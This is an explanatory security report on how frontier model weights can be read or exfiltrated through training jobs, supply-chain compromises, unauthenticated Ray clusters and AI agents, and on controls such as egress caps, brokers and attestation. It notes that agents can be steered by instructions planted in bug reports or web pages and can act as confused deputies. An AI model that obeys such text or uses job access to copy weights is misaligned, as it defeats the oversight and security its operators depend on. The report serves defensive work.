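A build pipeline is an automated service that tests new code, packages it into an image and publishes the image. Code in a pipeline runs under the pipeline's identity, which can usually publish images and may also be able to start test jobs. If the code alters the published image, it also runs in every job that uses the image, under that job's identity.

Pipelines often test a proposed change before anyone has approved it, so a person who can propose changes but not merge them may still be able to run code in the pipeline. Whether this exposes the weights depends on how the company separates those tests from the steps that publish images.

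An attack in May 2026 shows that attackers who control a build machine can publish code using the pipeline's identity. The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* reports that malicious versions of TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications, came from the project's own release pipeline. The attackers had taken control of the machine running the build, so they didn't need a stolen publishing password. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack* reports that a hacking group called TeamPCP released 84 malicious files across 42 packages on 11 May. A coordinated campaign compromised more than 170 packages that day.

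The packages reached two employee devices at OpenAI, and the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from its internal code repositories. OpenAI said it found no evidence that they had accessed user data or altered its software. The attack did not reach a training cluster, but a researcher's laptop often holds the credentials for merging code and submitting jobs.

### Packages from outside the company

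A training environment can contain hundreds of packages, many installed only because other packages depend on them. Outsiders maintain most of the packages. A package's code runs under the identity of whatever installs or loads it, which may be a researcher's login on a laptop, a pipeline's account during a build, or, inside a job, the account that can read the weights.

In December 2022, attackers got a malicious package into the nightly test versions of PyTorch, a machine-learning framework. PyTorch published one of its dependencies, torchtriton, in its own package index. The attackers uploaded a package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index for Python, and pip, the standard installation tool, gave PyPI priority. According to PyTorch, people who installed the nightly version on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package. The stable version was not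 affected.

The malicious program ran only if other code explicitly loaded the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. It collected environment variables, the user's SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and up to 1,000 files from the home directory. It skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more, so it could not have taken a large checkpoint, but it could have taken a cloud key from an environment variable, and that key might give access to the bucket where the checkpoint is stored.

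In March 2026, TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that gives programs a single interface to many AI models. According to Trend Micro, the code stole credentials, tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters and installed a backdoor for running further commands. Its targets included Kubernetes secrets.

CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* reports that the malicious versions of LiteLLM were online for about 40 minutes and leaked 153 gigabytes of credentials, potentially compromising more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 build pipelines. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) says more cautiously that the releases "may have exposed" credentials on this scale. These figures describe possible exposure, so attackers may have entered far fewer organisations.

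Reading LiteLLM's public source code might not have revealed the problem. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* uses the incident as an example of a distributed package that does not match its source. TeamPCP had also compromised a security tool earlier, Trivy, which companies run to scan their software for vulnerabilities.

The next case involved PyTorch Lightning, a framework that organises training programs. On 30 April 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* says they had taken over the publisher's account, and that the code gathered developers' credentials and published infected versions of packages, so a researcher who maintained a package could have passed the attack on to others. The project's advisory, in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026),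 has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

Because of these cases, E(o) has no exact value for the invented company. The company can count the 71 employees who can change code, images and templates, but not the outside maintainers or the people who might steal a maintainer's password.

### Model files and datasets that run code

Some model files can run code when a program opens them. Python's pickle format, which researchers have long used for saving models, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call other functions. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the numbers and a description of their layout. Recent versions of PyTorch block most such instructions by default, but users can turn this protection off and sometimes have to in order to load older files. A model with an unusual design may come with Python code that the loading program has to run.

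Loading plain text or images from a dataset doesn't normally run any code the dataset's creator wrote. But some datasets come with a script that downloads and converts the files, and others store examples as pickled objects, which can run code when loaded. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, described in the previous section, involved running code on a worker that processed datasets.

Code in a model file runs under the identity of the job that opens it. Suppose one of the 20 cleared researchers downloads a model from the internet to compare it with the company's own, and loads both in the same job. If the downloaded file contains malicious code, its author, who has no account at the company, can read the company's checkpoint. Evaluation jobs are particularly exposed because they load models from many sources. Deployment services have the same problem, as Unit 42 showed with its malicious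 model on Vertex AI.

### Ray clusters that accepted jobs from anyone

Until late 2025, Ray did not authenticate requests to its job interface. Anyone who could connect to it over the network could submit a job, which ran under the cluster's identity. An outsider therefore often didn't need to change anything that a job loads to run code on a Ray cluster.

Security researchers reported this flaw and four others in late 2023 to Anyscale, which develops Ray. Anyscale fixed the other four but disputed this one, CVE-2023-48022, saying that Ray exists to run code and that users should keep it inside a trusted network. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, published in March 2024, reported thousands of compromised servers, with evidence of attacks going back to September 2023. Many vulnerability scanners ignored the flaw because it was disputed, so security teams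 were often unaware of it.

The attackers mainly used the machines to mine cryptocurrency, but they also had access to valuable data. Many clusters ran as root, and some had access to the Kubernetes API. Oligo Security found database passwords, SSH keys and Hugging Face tokens, and said that attackers could steal models or tamper with them during training.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described further attacks, in a campaign that may have been active since September 2024. The attackers submitted a job to one machine and then used Ray's scheduling features to run their code on every other machine in the cluster. They also used hijacked clusters to search the internet for new victims. By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, compared with a few thousand in the first study, although not all were vulnerable and some were decoys.

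Lumelsky and Elbaz found proprietary model weights on some of the compromised machines. One server had a network folder containing a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of source code, models and datasets. They reported that attackers could have stolen such models, but not that any were stolen. They did establish that attackers had taken database credentials. Attackers who wanted weights rather than computing power could have read them with the same access.

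A cluster that isn't on the internet can also have this problem. Suppose the invented company runs a Ray cluster without authentication in its restricted namespace, under the account that can read the weights. Unless administrators limit network traffic, pods in one Kubernetes namespace can connect to pods in another. The 100 researchers who aren't allowed to create pods in the restricted namespace can send a job to Ray from their own pods, so all 120 submitters are effective readers again.

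Another Ray flaw put developers' own machines at risk. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) explains that a malicious web page could run commands on the computer of a developer who visited it while running Ray. Ray tried to reject requests from browsers by checking a label in each request, but some browsers let a page change that label. The commands ran with the developer's permissions, so they could use any storage keys on the computer. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw in November 2025, and in August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

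### What Ray's token changes

The same version introduced token authentication, which requires a client to send a secret with each request, but left it off by default. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, wrote that it would begin as "opt-out", which suggested that it would be on unless users disabled it. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* recorded the disabled default as a vulnerability in its own right, and in August 2026 Saglam still described the feature as opt-in.

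Ray is turning on authentication by default in stages. Version 2.59, which pepy.tech's *ray* dates to 2 October 2026, turns it on for local clusters. In that version, according to Ray's documentation, a user who starts a cluster's head node by hand without a token still gets an unauthenticated cluster, along with a warning. Version 2.61 extends the default to every cluster. Many users will take time to upgrade, since the most downloaded version over the previous quarter was 2.56.1, with 14% of downloads.

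The token stops people who have only network access, so it would have blocked the two campaigns against exposed servers. However, it doesn't identify the submitter. Ray's documentation describes a single secret that all nodes and clients use and that never expires. If the 20 cleared researchers share a Ray cluster, they all submit jobs with the same token. When one of them leaves the project, the company has to restart the cluster with a new token to remove that person's access.

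By default, Ray stores the token as unencrypted text in the user's home directory, where code running as that user can read it. On Kubernetes, Ray's controller stores the token as a secret. Colleagues who share the namespace can attach that secret to their own pods, so the token adds little protection against them.

### AI agents as submitters

An AI agent that does research can write a training program, submit it and read the results. The scheduler treats the agent like any other submitter, and what the agent can read depends on the identity the company gives it.

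The simplest arrangement is to let the agent use the researcher's login. The agent can then read every checkpoint that the researcher can, even if its task involves none of them, and the logs record only the researcher's name. If the 20 cleared researchers each run 10 agents, E(o) still counts 20 people, but 200 agents can also choose to open the checkpoint.

A company could instead run all its agents under one service account. That account needs all the access that any agent's task requires, and anyone who can give an agent a task can use that access. If 30 product managers can assign tasks to agents but aren't allowed to submit jobs, and the account can read the checkpoint, those 30 people become effective readers, with the agent acting as a confused deputy.

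An agent can also mistake text it reads for instructions. A bug report or web page might contain a request to run a particular program, and an agent that follows it submits a job for whoever wrote the request. Developers train models to resist this, but the training isn't reliable enough to make every text an agent reads harmless.

Giving each task its own account, with access only to the checkpoint it needs, avoids most of these problems and makes the logs more useful. It also requires creating and removing accounts far more often than most companies do for people.

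The scheduler's limits on machines and running time apply to agents too, but they don't restrict which files a job reads. The researcher in the earlier example had to submit jobs for a month to be likely to share a machine with a restricted job. An agent could submit that many in a night.

Agents may also be able to use the other routes, such as merging code or publishing images. If an agent proposes a change under its own account and can approve it with its researcher's login, a rule requiring two people to approve each change no longer guarantees that even one person has read it.

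## Does reading weights inside a job mean being able to take them out?

No, a submitter whose job can read the weights can take them out of the cluster only if enough data can leave. Large models take up so much space that a strict limit on outgoing data can make copying them out take years. But the limit does little to stop someone from running the model inside the cluster, and it doesn't stop a job from saving a new copy where more people can read it.

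### Loading, using and removing

Any job that trains or runs the model has to load its weights, which means copying them from storage into the memory of the machines that run the job.

Using the model means running it, for example to answer questions or write code. Taking the weights out means copying them to a machine the company doesn't control. Anyone with the copy can run the model without the company's monitoring or restrictions, and the company can't take the copy back.

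The effective readers counted in earlier sections can load the weights, and nearly all of them can also use the model. Whether they can take the weights out depends on what their jobs are allowed to send out.

Every useful job sends data out, normally as logs and result files, and a training job also saves new checkpoints. Many clusters also let jobs open network connections, for example to download packages, and these connections can usually carry data in both directions. The company has approved all these outputs, so their existence is no sign of theft. The amount of data reveals theft, because a job's logs are rarely close to the size of a large model.

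A training job's outputs are small except for new checkpoints, which are as large as the weights. A company therefore can't limit the size of everything a job writes. It has to let the job write its checkpoints to storage inside the cluster and limit what leaves the cluster as a whole.

### How long a copy takes

The time needed to copy a model out is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

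t = n × b / r

n is the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), b is the number of bits that each one takes up, and r is the number of bits that can leave per second.

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters of 16 bits each. Its weights total 16 trillion bits, or 2 terabytes. Copying them out takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, or about 185 days at 1 megabit a second.

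A thief may not need all 16 bits of each parameter. Developers often round parameters to fewer bits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, and RAND notes that 4-bit versions still perform decently. The table shows how the times change, with a small fine-tuned adapter in the last row.

| What leaves | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model, 16 bits per parameter | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 185 days |
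| Whole model, 8 bits per parameter | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 93 days |
| Whole model, 4 bits per parameter | 500 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 46 days |
| Adapter with 1 billion parameters, 16 bits each | 2 gigabytes | 2 seconds | 4.4 hours |

RAND recommends planning for worse than the 4-bit case. Many large models use only some parts of the network on any given input, and RAND warns that a quarter of such a model's weights alone might provide dangerous capabilities. It advises companies to assume that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its size in memory. On that assumption, the example model counts as 200 gigabytes, which would take about 19 days to transfer out at 1 megabit a second. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) likewise warns that compression can make theft much quicker.

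Limits on outgoing data do little to protect adapters, because adapters are small. This matters most if the company adapted a model that anyone can download, because the adapter is then the only secret part.

### How slow is slow enough?

Slowing a theft helps only if someone notices it in time or the model loses its value first. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) distinguishes leaks by their speed. A fast leak, such as the 27-minute copy, is over before anyone can intervene. A leak that takes days or weeks gives the security team a chance to find and stop it. A leak that takes months or years may leave the thief with an outdated model.

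A hard cap on outgoing data has an advantage over the access controls described so far, each of which can fail because of one missing check. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued in 2024 that such a cap might protect the weights even if an attacker completely controlled the servers that run the model. The guarantee holds only if the cap counts all outgoing connections together.

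A provider that serves customers can't easily set a low cap on outgoing data. According to Rinberg and colleagues, hundreds of gigabytes a day often flow in and out of a provider's data centres. If 200 gigabytes of that were outgoing, normal operation would send out as much data as the whole example model every ten days. Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether the model would really have produced the outgoing answers. They estimate that for a 1-terabyte model, with about a terabyte of traffic a day, this would increase the time needed to steal the weights from about one day to more than 200. They tested the method on models of up to 30 billion parameters, so its performance on much larger ones is less certain.

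*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the text of the answers, which would let a provider set a lower cap without cutting customers off.

A training cluster doesn't serve customers, and its researchers mainly need logs, measurements and small result files. A company that separates training from serving can therefore set a much lower cap on outbound data for the training cluster than for the serving cluster.

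### The limits that RAND proposes

At Security Level 3, one of RAND's options is to let authorised researchers run any code on the weights, as long as the total output stays below about 1% of the weights' size per year. For the example model, that is 20 gigabytes a year. RAND also suggests giving each researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte a month and limiting the number of accounts with a quota to, for example, 50. If all 50 used their full quota, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, which is more than the 4-bit version of the example model. The quotas therefore don't replace the overall cap.

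At Security Level 4, the limit covers every permanent connection between the protected machines and the outside, and hardware enforces it, for example through cables that can carry only a little data. RAND suggests limiting the total to about 5% of the weights' size per year but says more research is needed to set the figure accurately. For the example model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits a second. At that rate, copying out the full model would take 20 years and the 4-bit version 5 years, but the 2-gigabyte adapter would take only about a week.

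These figures suit a training cluster better than a commercial service. A provider that sent out 200 gigabytes a day from one protected group of machines would use up the year's allowance in half a day.

One of RAND's options at Security Level 5 is a completely isolated network. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave it by any means, including discs and paper. Over a year that is 30% of the example model, so for a model of this size the cap is looser than the one at Security Level 4. RAND also wants several people to review and approve everything that leaves the network, and expects such transfers to be rare.

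### Weight enclaves

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) turns RAND's highest security level into more detailed requirements. It is a preliminary draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies and security specialists.

The draft places the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of a company network that has no internet connection. All work that needs direct access to the weights, including training and fine-tuning, happens inside an enclave. Hardware limits how much data can leave it, and larger transfers must go on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to choose the limit according to the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

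Where this limit is placed matters for submitted jobs. A cap at the edge of the company's network stops data from reaching the internet but lets it move freely between teams. A cap around an enclave also separates the weights from the company's other researchers. In the invented company, the enclave cap would separate the restricted jobs of the 20 cleared researchers from the machines that the other 100 use.

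Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that limiting outgoing data may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. They also say that the approach assumes models are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that companies need other controls where this isn't true. To stay within the limit, a company can move systems that use a lot of data into the enclave or summarise results before sending them out.

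### What Anthropic has said

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced preliminary limits on outgoing data in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the limits apply to the secure computing environments that hold its weights, and that its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become low enough that an attacker would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. The announcement gives no figure for the limits.

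In 2025 Anthropic presented the limits mainly as a way to detect theft, and they were not yet close to a hard cap of the kind RAND describes. Anthropic also reported a side benefit: setting the limits forced it to find out how data was leaving its internal systems. In its accompanying ASL-3 report, Anthropic said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

The same report says ASL-3 does not aim to stop insiders who have access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Researchers who submit jobs that load the weights seem to fit that description. Anthropic requires a second person to approve employee access to the weights, and the limits on outgoing data may also catch an insider, but the company did not claim to be protected against these insiders.

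Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has a section on the security of model weights. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the models' growing hacking abilities are the main reason for changes throughout the August edition, including in its appendix on weight security.

### Misuse inside the cluster

A data-rate limit that would make copying out the weights take years hardly slows down text. A ten-page answer is about 30 kilobytes, which takes a quarter of a second to send at 1 megabit a second. Even at RAND's strictest example rate, 400 kilobytes an hour, more than 100 pages can get out every hour. Any of the invented company's effective readers, or an AI agent that submits jobs, could therefore run the model without its usual safety filters and copy out the answers.

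Two cases at Anthropic show that people can use a model in unintended ways through ordinary access, without copying any weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, says that an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access. Neither case involved a training job, but a job that loads the weights gives its submitter at least as much freedom, because the submitter also controls the code that runs the model.

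A model's outputs can be valuable even without its weights. Thiergart and colleagues count outputs among the assets to protect, because a rival can train another model to imitate them. They also expect the value of the most capable models to come increasingly from research inside the company. Someone who can run jobs on the cluster can already use the model for that research. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* recommends that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable model internally, and that they include signs of insider threats for regulators to see in confidence.

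Misuse inside the cluster is still less serious than theft of the weights. The misuser needs the company's GPUs, which leaves a record in the scheduler, and the company can end the access by stopping the job. Once a copy is outside, the company has no record of how it is used and can't cut off access to it.

### New checkpoints and new readers

A limit at the edge of the cluster also doesn't affect copies that stay inside. Suppose one of the 20 cleared researchers fine-tunes the restricted checkpoint and the job saves the result in a shared folder that all 120 submitters can read. The original's access list hasn't changed, so E(o) is still 20, but 120 people can now read nearly the same model.

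To find everyone who can read the model, an auditor has to add up the readers of all its copies:

R(o) = ⋃ E(c), for every checkpoint c in C(o)

C(o) is the set containing o and every other checkpoint that contains o's weights or a version fine-tuned from them. In the example, R(o) is 120 even though the company protected the original correctly.

A job that saves a checkpoint every four hours for 30 days writes 180 copies of the weights. At 2 terabytes each, they take up 360 terabytes, so somebody will probably move the older ones to cheaper storage, which may have a different access list. Other jobs make more copies when they convert the weights to another format or prepare them for testing.

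RAND addresses this starting at Security Level 2, which requires companies to either prevent copies that break their storage rules or search for them regularly. Security Level 3 calls for keeping the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, where researchers can't simply make another copy. A weight enclave would also help if the shared folder were outside it. Under a transfer limit like RAND's at Security Level 4, a full-size checkpoint would take too long to reach the folder to be useful, but an adapter could still get there in time.

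## Which controls limit what a submitted job can read, and what do they cost?

The most useful control is usually to give each sensitive checkpoint its own workload identity and let very few people run jobs under it. In the invented company, 120 people could submit a job that reads the weights, and this control cuts that number to 12. It doesn't stop people who can change the code in those 12 people's jobs or break into the machines that run them, so a company also needs controls on code, machines and decryption keys. The stricter of these controls slow down research, and experts disagree about whether they are worth it.

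### What the standards require

RAND treats code that can access the weights as a sensitive interaction from Security Level 2 up. That level isn't meant to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. The rules that would reduce the number of effective readers begin at Security Level 3, where even authorised users may not read a copy of the weights directly. They have to use an interface that makes copying difficult, and RAND limits how many people may use the most flexible interfaces.

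| Kind of access | What a researcher can do | Who may have it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed functions | Run or train the model through functions that the security team has checked | People with a concrete need |
| Output-limited environment | Run any code on the weights, with a cap on how much data comes out | At most 100 people |
| Isolated network | Run any code with unlimited output, on machines without outside connections | At most 50 people |
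| Authorised copying | Make another full copy of the weights | At most 20 people |

The invented company's 120 submitters would exceed even the largest of these limits. RAND also calls for permissions to expire unless renewed, two people to approve every update to sensitive code, and security staff to review sensitive actions before they happen.

Thiergart and colleagues set stricter rules for code in their draft standard for Security Level 5. Their weight enclaves may run only software that is on an approved list and has been tested and cryptographically signed. They prohibit interactive coding environments, in which a researcher types a command and sees the result immediately. Two authorised people must approve operations on the weights, and at least one must be a custodian with the highest of five levels of vetting.

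Most companies follow more general security standards, which cover checkpoints in less detail. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compared widely used standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and several from the US standards agency NIST, with the needs of data centres that train frontier models. It found that these standards don't sufficiently cover checkpoint integrity or access. The foundation recommends adding AI-specific requirements to NIST's existing controls and protecting checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system.

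General rules such as "give each user the least access they need" still apply to checkpoints. But if a standard never mentions checkpoints, an auditor who follows it may not think to ask who can read them through a job.

### What AI developers have published

Anthropic's two-party control covers any employee who needs access to model weights. According to Anthropic, the employee has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, and the permission then expires automatically. This will reduce the number of people who can in effect read the weights only if it also covers jobs that load them, since a researcher who can submit such a job doesn't need to request access to the weights file.

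Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes two-party approval as an established practice that the company took from other security-conscious organisations. Outside auditors reviewed Anthropic's first design for these protections and suggested improvements. When the report was published in May 2025, the company still listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as future work, so some people or systems could evidently avoid them.

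OpenAI's in-house tool, AccessManager, gives researchers limited, temporary access, according to Maginative. Changes to OpenAI's infrastructure need approval from several people. In August 2026, SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes (isolated environments) for any workload that runs untrusted code or code written by a model. A sandbox limits what a job can do to the rest of the cluster but not what the job can read under its own identity, so OpenAI would need both sandboxes and access controls.

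### A separate identity for each project

In the example, all the invented company's jobs at first run under one account that can read the checkpoint, and E(o) is 120. The company then creates a separate account for the project that uses the checkpoint and removes the shared account's read access. Only 12 people, including the 8 direct readers, can run jobs under the new account, so E(o) falls to 12.

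On Kubernetes, the new account needs its own namespace. On a managed cloud service, only the 12 people may have the delegation permission, and the default identity must have no access to the checkpoint.

This control uses no extra computing power, but administrators have to maintain more accounts. A job that compares two restricted models needs a separate account for that pair, and 10 restricted models make 45 possible pairs. Most pairs will never need an account, but a company that creates them on request will collect accounts with broad access that nobody remembers to delete.

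The figure of 12 also counts only people who can submit jobs. They are among the 71 people from the section on planted code who can change the training library, the base image or the job template. Unless the company also controls the code, E(o) is 71.

### Checking the submitter as well as the job

A company can require that both the submitter and the job's identity have permission to read the checkpoint. Call J(o) the list of people whose jobs may read checkpoint o. A job that u submits under identity w can then read o only if

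u is in J(o), and w can read o.

This addresses the confused deputy problem because the submitter no longer gains anything from the job's greater authority. It also protects against mistakes. If an administrator accidentally lets all 120 submitters use the weight-reading account, the 108 who aren't in J(o) still can't read the checkpoint.

J(o) can differ from the storage system's list of direct readers. The company could put the 12 researchers in J(o) and remove everyone from that list. The 12 could then use the weights in jobs but couldn't open the file from a login node, which is close to what RAND recommends at Security Level 3.

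Slurm gets a similar result, but only if every submitter has direct read access. On Kubernetes, the pod's token doesn't name the submitter, so the storage system has nobody to check. The company can put a service of its own, often called a broker, between the jobs and the storage:

1. The job asks the broker for access to a checkpoint and presents its token.
2. The broker uses the token to identify the pod, and looks up in the cluster's records who submitted the job.
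3. It checks that person against J(o) and the job's identity against the storage permissions.
4. If both checks succeed, it gives the job a temporary credential for that one checkpoint.

On AWS, a program that requests temporary credentials for a role can attach an extra policy, which limits the credentials to permissions that both the role and the policy allow. The broker has to make this request, because a job that made its own could leave out the policy. The job's account must also have no other access to the bucket.

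The broker can read every restricted checkpoint, so it becomes an attractive target for attackers. If it took the submitter's name from the job instead of the cluster's records, a submitter could enter a colleague's name and use that colleague's access. Automated pipelines have no human submitter, so the company has to assign each one an owner. If the submitter of a long training run leaves the company partway through, the broker will refuse to renew the job's credentials and the run may stop.

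The check doesn't stop planted code. If a permitted researcher's job contains a malicious package, the submitter and identity are both permitted, so the broker will let the package read the weights.

### Rules on which identity a user may choose

An admission rule can stop a user from naming the weight-reading account in a job request. Researchers barely notice the rule because it only affects people who choose an account they shouldn't. The rule has to cover every type of job object, not just pods, for the reasons given in the Kubernetes section.

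Some people can avoid the rule or change it, and they belong in E(o) as well. Kubernetes describes several permissions that have this effect:

- People with access to a node's "proxy" interface can run commands in any pod on that node. Neither admission control nor the audit log covers these commands. Even permission to send "get" requests, which sounds read-only, is enough.
- People who can edit a namespace can change its labels, which may loosen the security rules that apply there.
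- People who control an admission webhook (an outside service that the API server consults about each request) can read every object that the cluster admits. Some webhooks can also alter objects, for example by replacing the image in a pod request.

The company also has to decide what the cluster does when the service that checks requests is down. If the cluster rejects all jobs, a fault in that small program can stop research. If it accepts them unchecked, anyone who notices the fault can use any account.

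### Reviewed code and signed images

People can still gain indirect access to the weights through the library, the base image and the template until the company controls which code can run under the account that can read them. A typical design for this control has five steps.

1. A researcher proposes a change to the code, and somebody else reads and approves it.
2. A build pipeline turns the approved code into a container image and calculates its digest, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the image.
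3. The pipeline signs the digest with a key that the researchers can't use.
4. When somebody submits a job, admission control checks the signature. It also requires the request to name the image by its digest, not by a movable tag.
5. The node downloads and runs exactly that image.

If every change to the library, the base image and the template needs another person's approval, none of the 59 people outside the group of 12 can put code into a job on their own. This brings E(o) back to 12, although two of the 59 could still do it together.

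RAND warns that companies must also remove ways to bypass review, such as direct access to the files or an option to force a change through. At Security Level 4, it adds a wait of at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the weight interface and submitting it. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled two employees' laptops could propose and approve a malicious change overnight.

The signature covers only the image. Most training images contain Python, which runs whatever script it receives. If the job request can set the command, attach a shared folder of scripts or load a model file that contains code, unreviewed code can still run inside a correctly signed image. To prevent this, the company has to set the command itself and let submitters change only settings such as the learning rate. The 12 researchers then can't run their own code on the weights, which many would find hard to accept.

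Review also covers only the code that somebody reads. A pipeline that installed the malicious version of LiteLLM in March 2026 would have signed an image containing it. RAND recommends SLSA, a framework for showing how and where software was built, but notes that SLSA doesn't cover a program's dependencies or rule out malicious code from the supplier. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages. A company would have to put a lot of work into securing one or build its own.

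Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code, signatures on every change, and designated teams that own critical parts. It uses its Claude models to help review routine changes. Anthropic says these measures don't significantly slow its engineers, though it publishes no measurements. The measures apply to repositories that the company already considers sensitive. Experimental code changes many times a day, and Google has conceded that reviewing such code before it runs works poorly.

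### A second approver for jobs that read frontier checkpoints

A company that lets the 12 researchers run their own code can require a second person to approve each job that reads its most valuable checkpoints, so that no researcher can read those weights alone. Stealing them then has to involve both a researcher and an approver, each either complicit or deceived. If 4 members of the security team act as approvers, there are 48 possible pairs. If the 12 researchers approve each other's jobs, there are 66, and close colleagues may check less carefully.

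The approval has to apply to a particular version of the code. On Slurm, for example, a submitter could get approval and then change the programs that the job's script calls. An approver who sees only a job's name and purpose is vouching only for the submitter.

If each of the 12 researchers submits 5 jobs a day and an approver spends 10 minutes on each, approvals take 10 hours a day. Approving a researcher for a week at a time would take much less time but leave the code unchecked. AI agents make the problem worse because they can submit dozens of jobs at night, when no approver is awake. A reasonable compromise is to let agents start only fixed, reviewed programs under the weight-reading account, so approvers can spend their time on new code.

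Time limits on permission to read the weights help even when the approver does little checking. If permission lasts 8 hours and only 3 of the 12 researchers need the weights on a given day, an attacker who steals a laptop from one of the other 9 can't start a job on the weights without asking for approval.

### Dedicated machines

Container escapes bypass identity controls. To limit this risk, RAND recommends at Security Level 3 that machines holding weights, or the keys to them, should not run less secure applications or be shared with other organisations, as ordinary cloud machines often are. Kubernetes similarly advises administrators to keep pods with powerful service accounts on few nodes and away from less trusted pods.

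Running the restricted jobs on their own machines removes the other 108 submitters from S(o), the group that could reach the weights through an escape flaw.

The main cost of reserving machines is idle hardware. In the earlier example, restricted jobs used an average of 40 of the cluster's 500 machines. If the company reserves 60 to cover busy periods, an average of 20 expensive machines, or 4% of the cluster, stand idle. The company could lend them to ordinary jobs and wipe them afterwards, but then it has to trust that the wipe works.

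On Kubernetes, administrators can mark a node to keep ordinary pods off it. But submitters write their own pod requests, and a request can declare that the pod tolerates the mark. So the cluster also needs an admission rule that limits who may use that declaration.

Running jobs on separate machines doesn't stop attacks over the network or on the systems that manage the cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of these systems, such as the scheduler or the controllers that update firmware, can spread across the whole cluster. It recommends treating the management network as one of the most sensitive parts of the data centre.

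### Keys released only to verified workloads

An ordinary key management system gives a checkpoint's decryption key to any program with the right identity. A stricter one also uses attestation to check which program is making the request. The hardware measures the software it has started and signs the measurement with a key built into the chip. The key management system compares the measurement with a list of approved software and releases the decryption key only if it finds a match.

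Attestation is usually part of confidential computing, in which the processor keeps a program's memory encrypted or otherwise closed to the rest of the machine. A stolen service-account token is then not enough to decrypt a checkpoint, and someone with root on the host can't simply read the weights from memory. Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, those who discussed the technology overwhelmingly agreed it was an important next step. RAND requires it at Security Level 4 where it is available. The protected environment must generate the encryption key itself, run only audited, signed code, and output nothing but the model's response.

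In mid-2024 RAND considered trusted computing not yet ready for production use on GPUs, and Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a protected environment in the machine's main processor, although the draft standard calls for the accelerator to enforce it alone. Manufacturers also don't promise to resist physical attacks. Companies have to ask for stronger features while a chip is still being designed, years before they can buy it. OpenAI wants trusted computing for AI accelerators as one of the protections for model weights, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*.

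Attestation identifies a program but doesn't establish whether it is safe. If the approved list includes a general training image that runs any script, a submitter can still use that image to read the weights. The control is therefore only as strict as the list, which someone has to update every time the code changes.

Even a strict list may not be enough, because a submitter can combine individually harmless operations. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. In RAND's example, a function that returns one weight at a time looks harmless, but a program can call it until it has all of them. The draft standard suggests two defences. The chip's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, or developers could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these leak nothing.

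### Matching a read to a person

Storage logs record the service account, not the researcher, so an investigator has to join them to the scheduler's records. Suppose the storage log shows that the weight-reading account opened the checkpoint at 02:14 from node 37's address. The investigator looks for jobs that were running on node 37 under that account then. If there was only one, the scheduler's record shows who submitted it.

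Several things can spoil the match:

- Two jobs under the same account may share the node. On Kubernetes each pod has its own address, but traffic to outside storage often carries the node's address instead.
- The recorded creator of the pod may be a controller. The investigator then has to find the TrainJob behind the pod and look in the API server's audit log for the person who created it.
- The cluster may have deleted its records of finished jobs. The company needs to copy them elsewhere as they are created.
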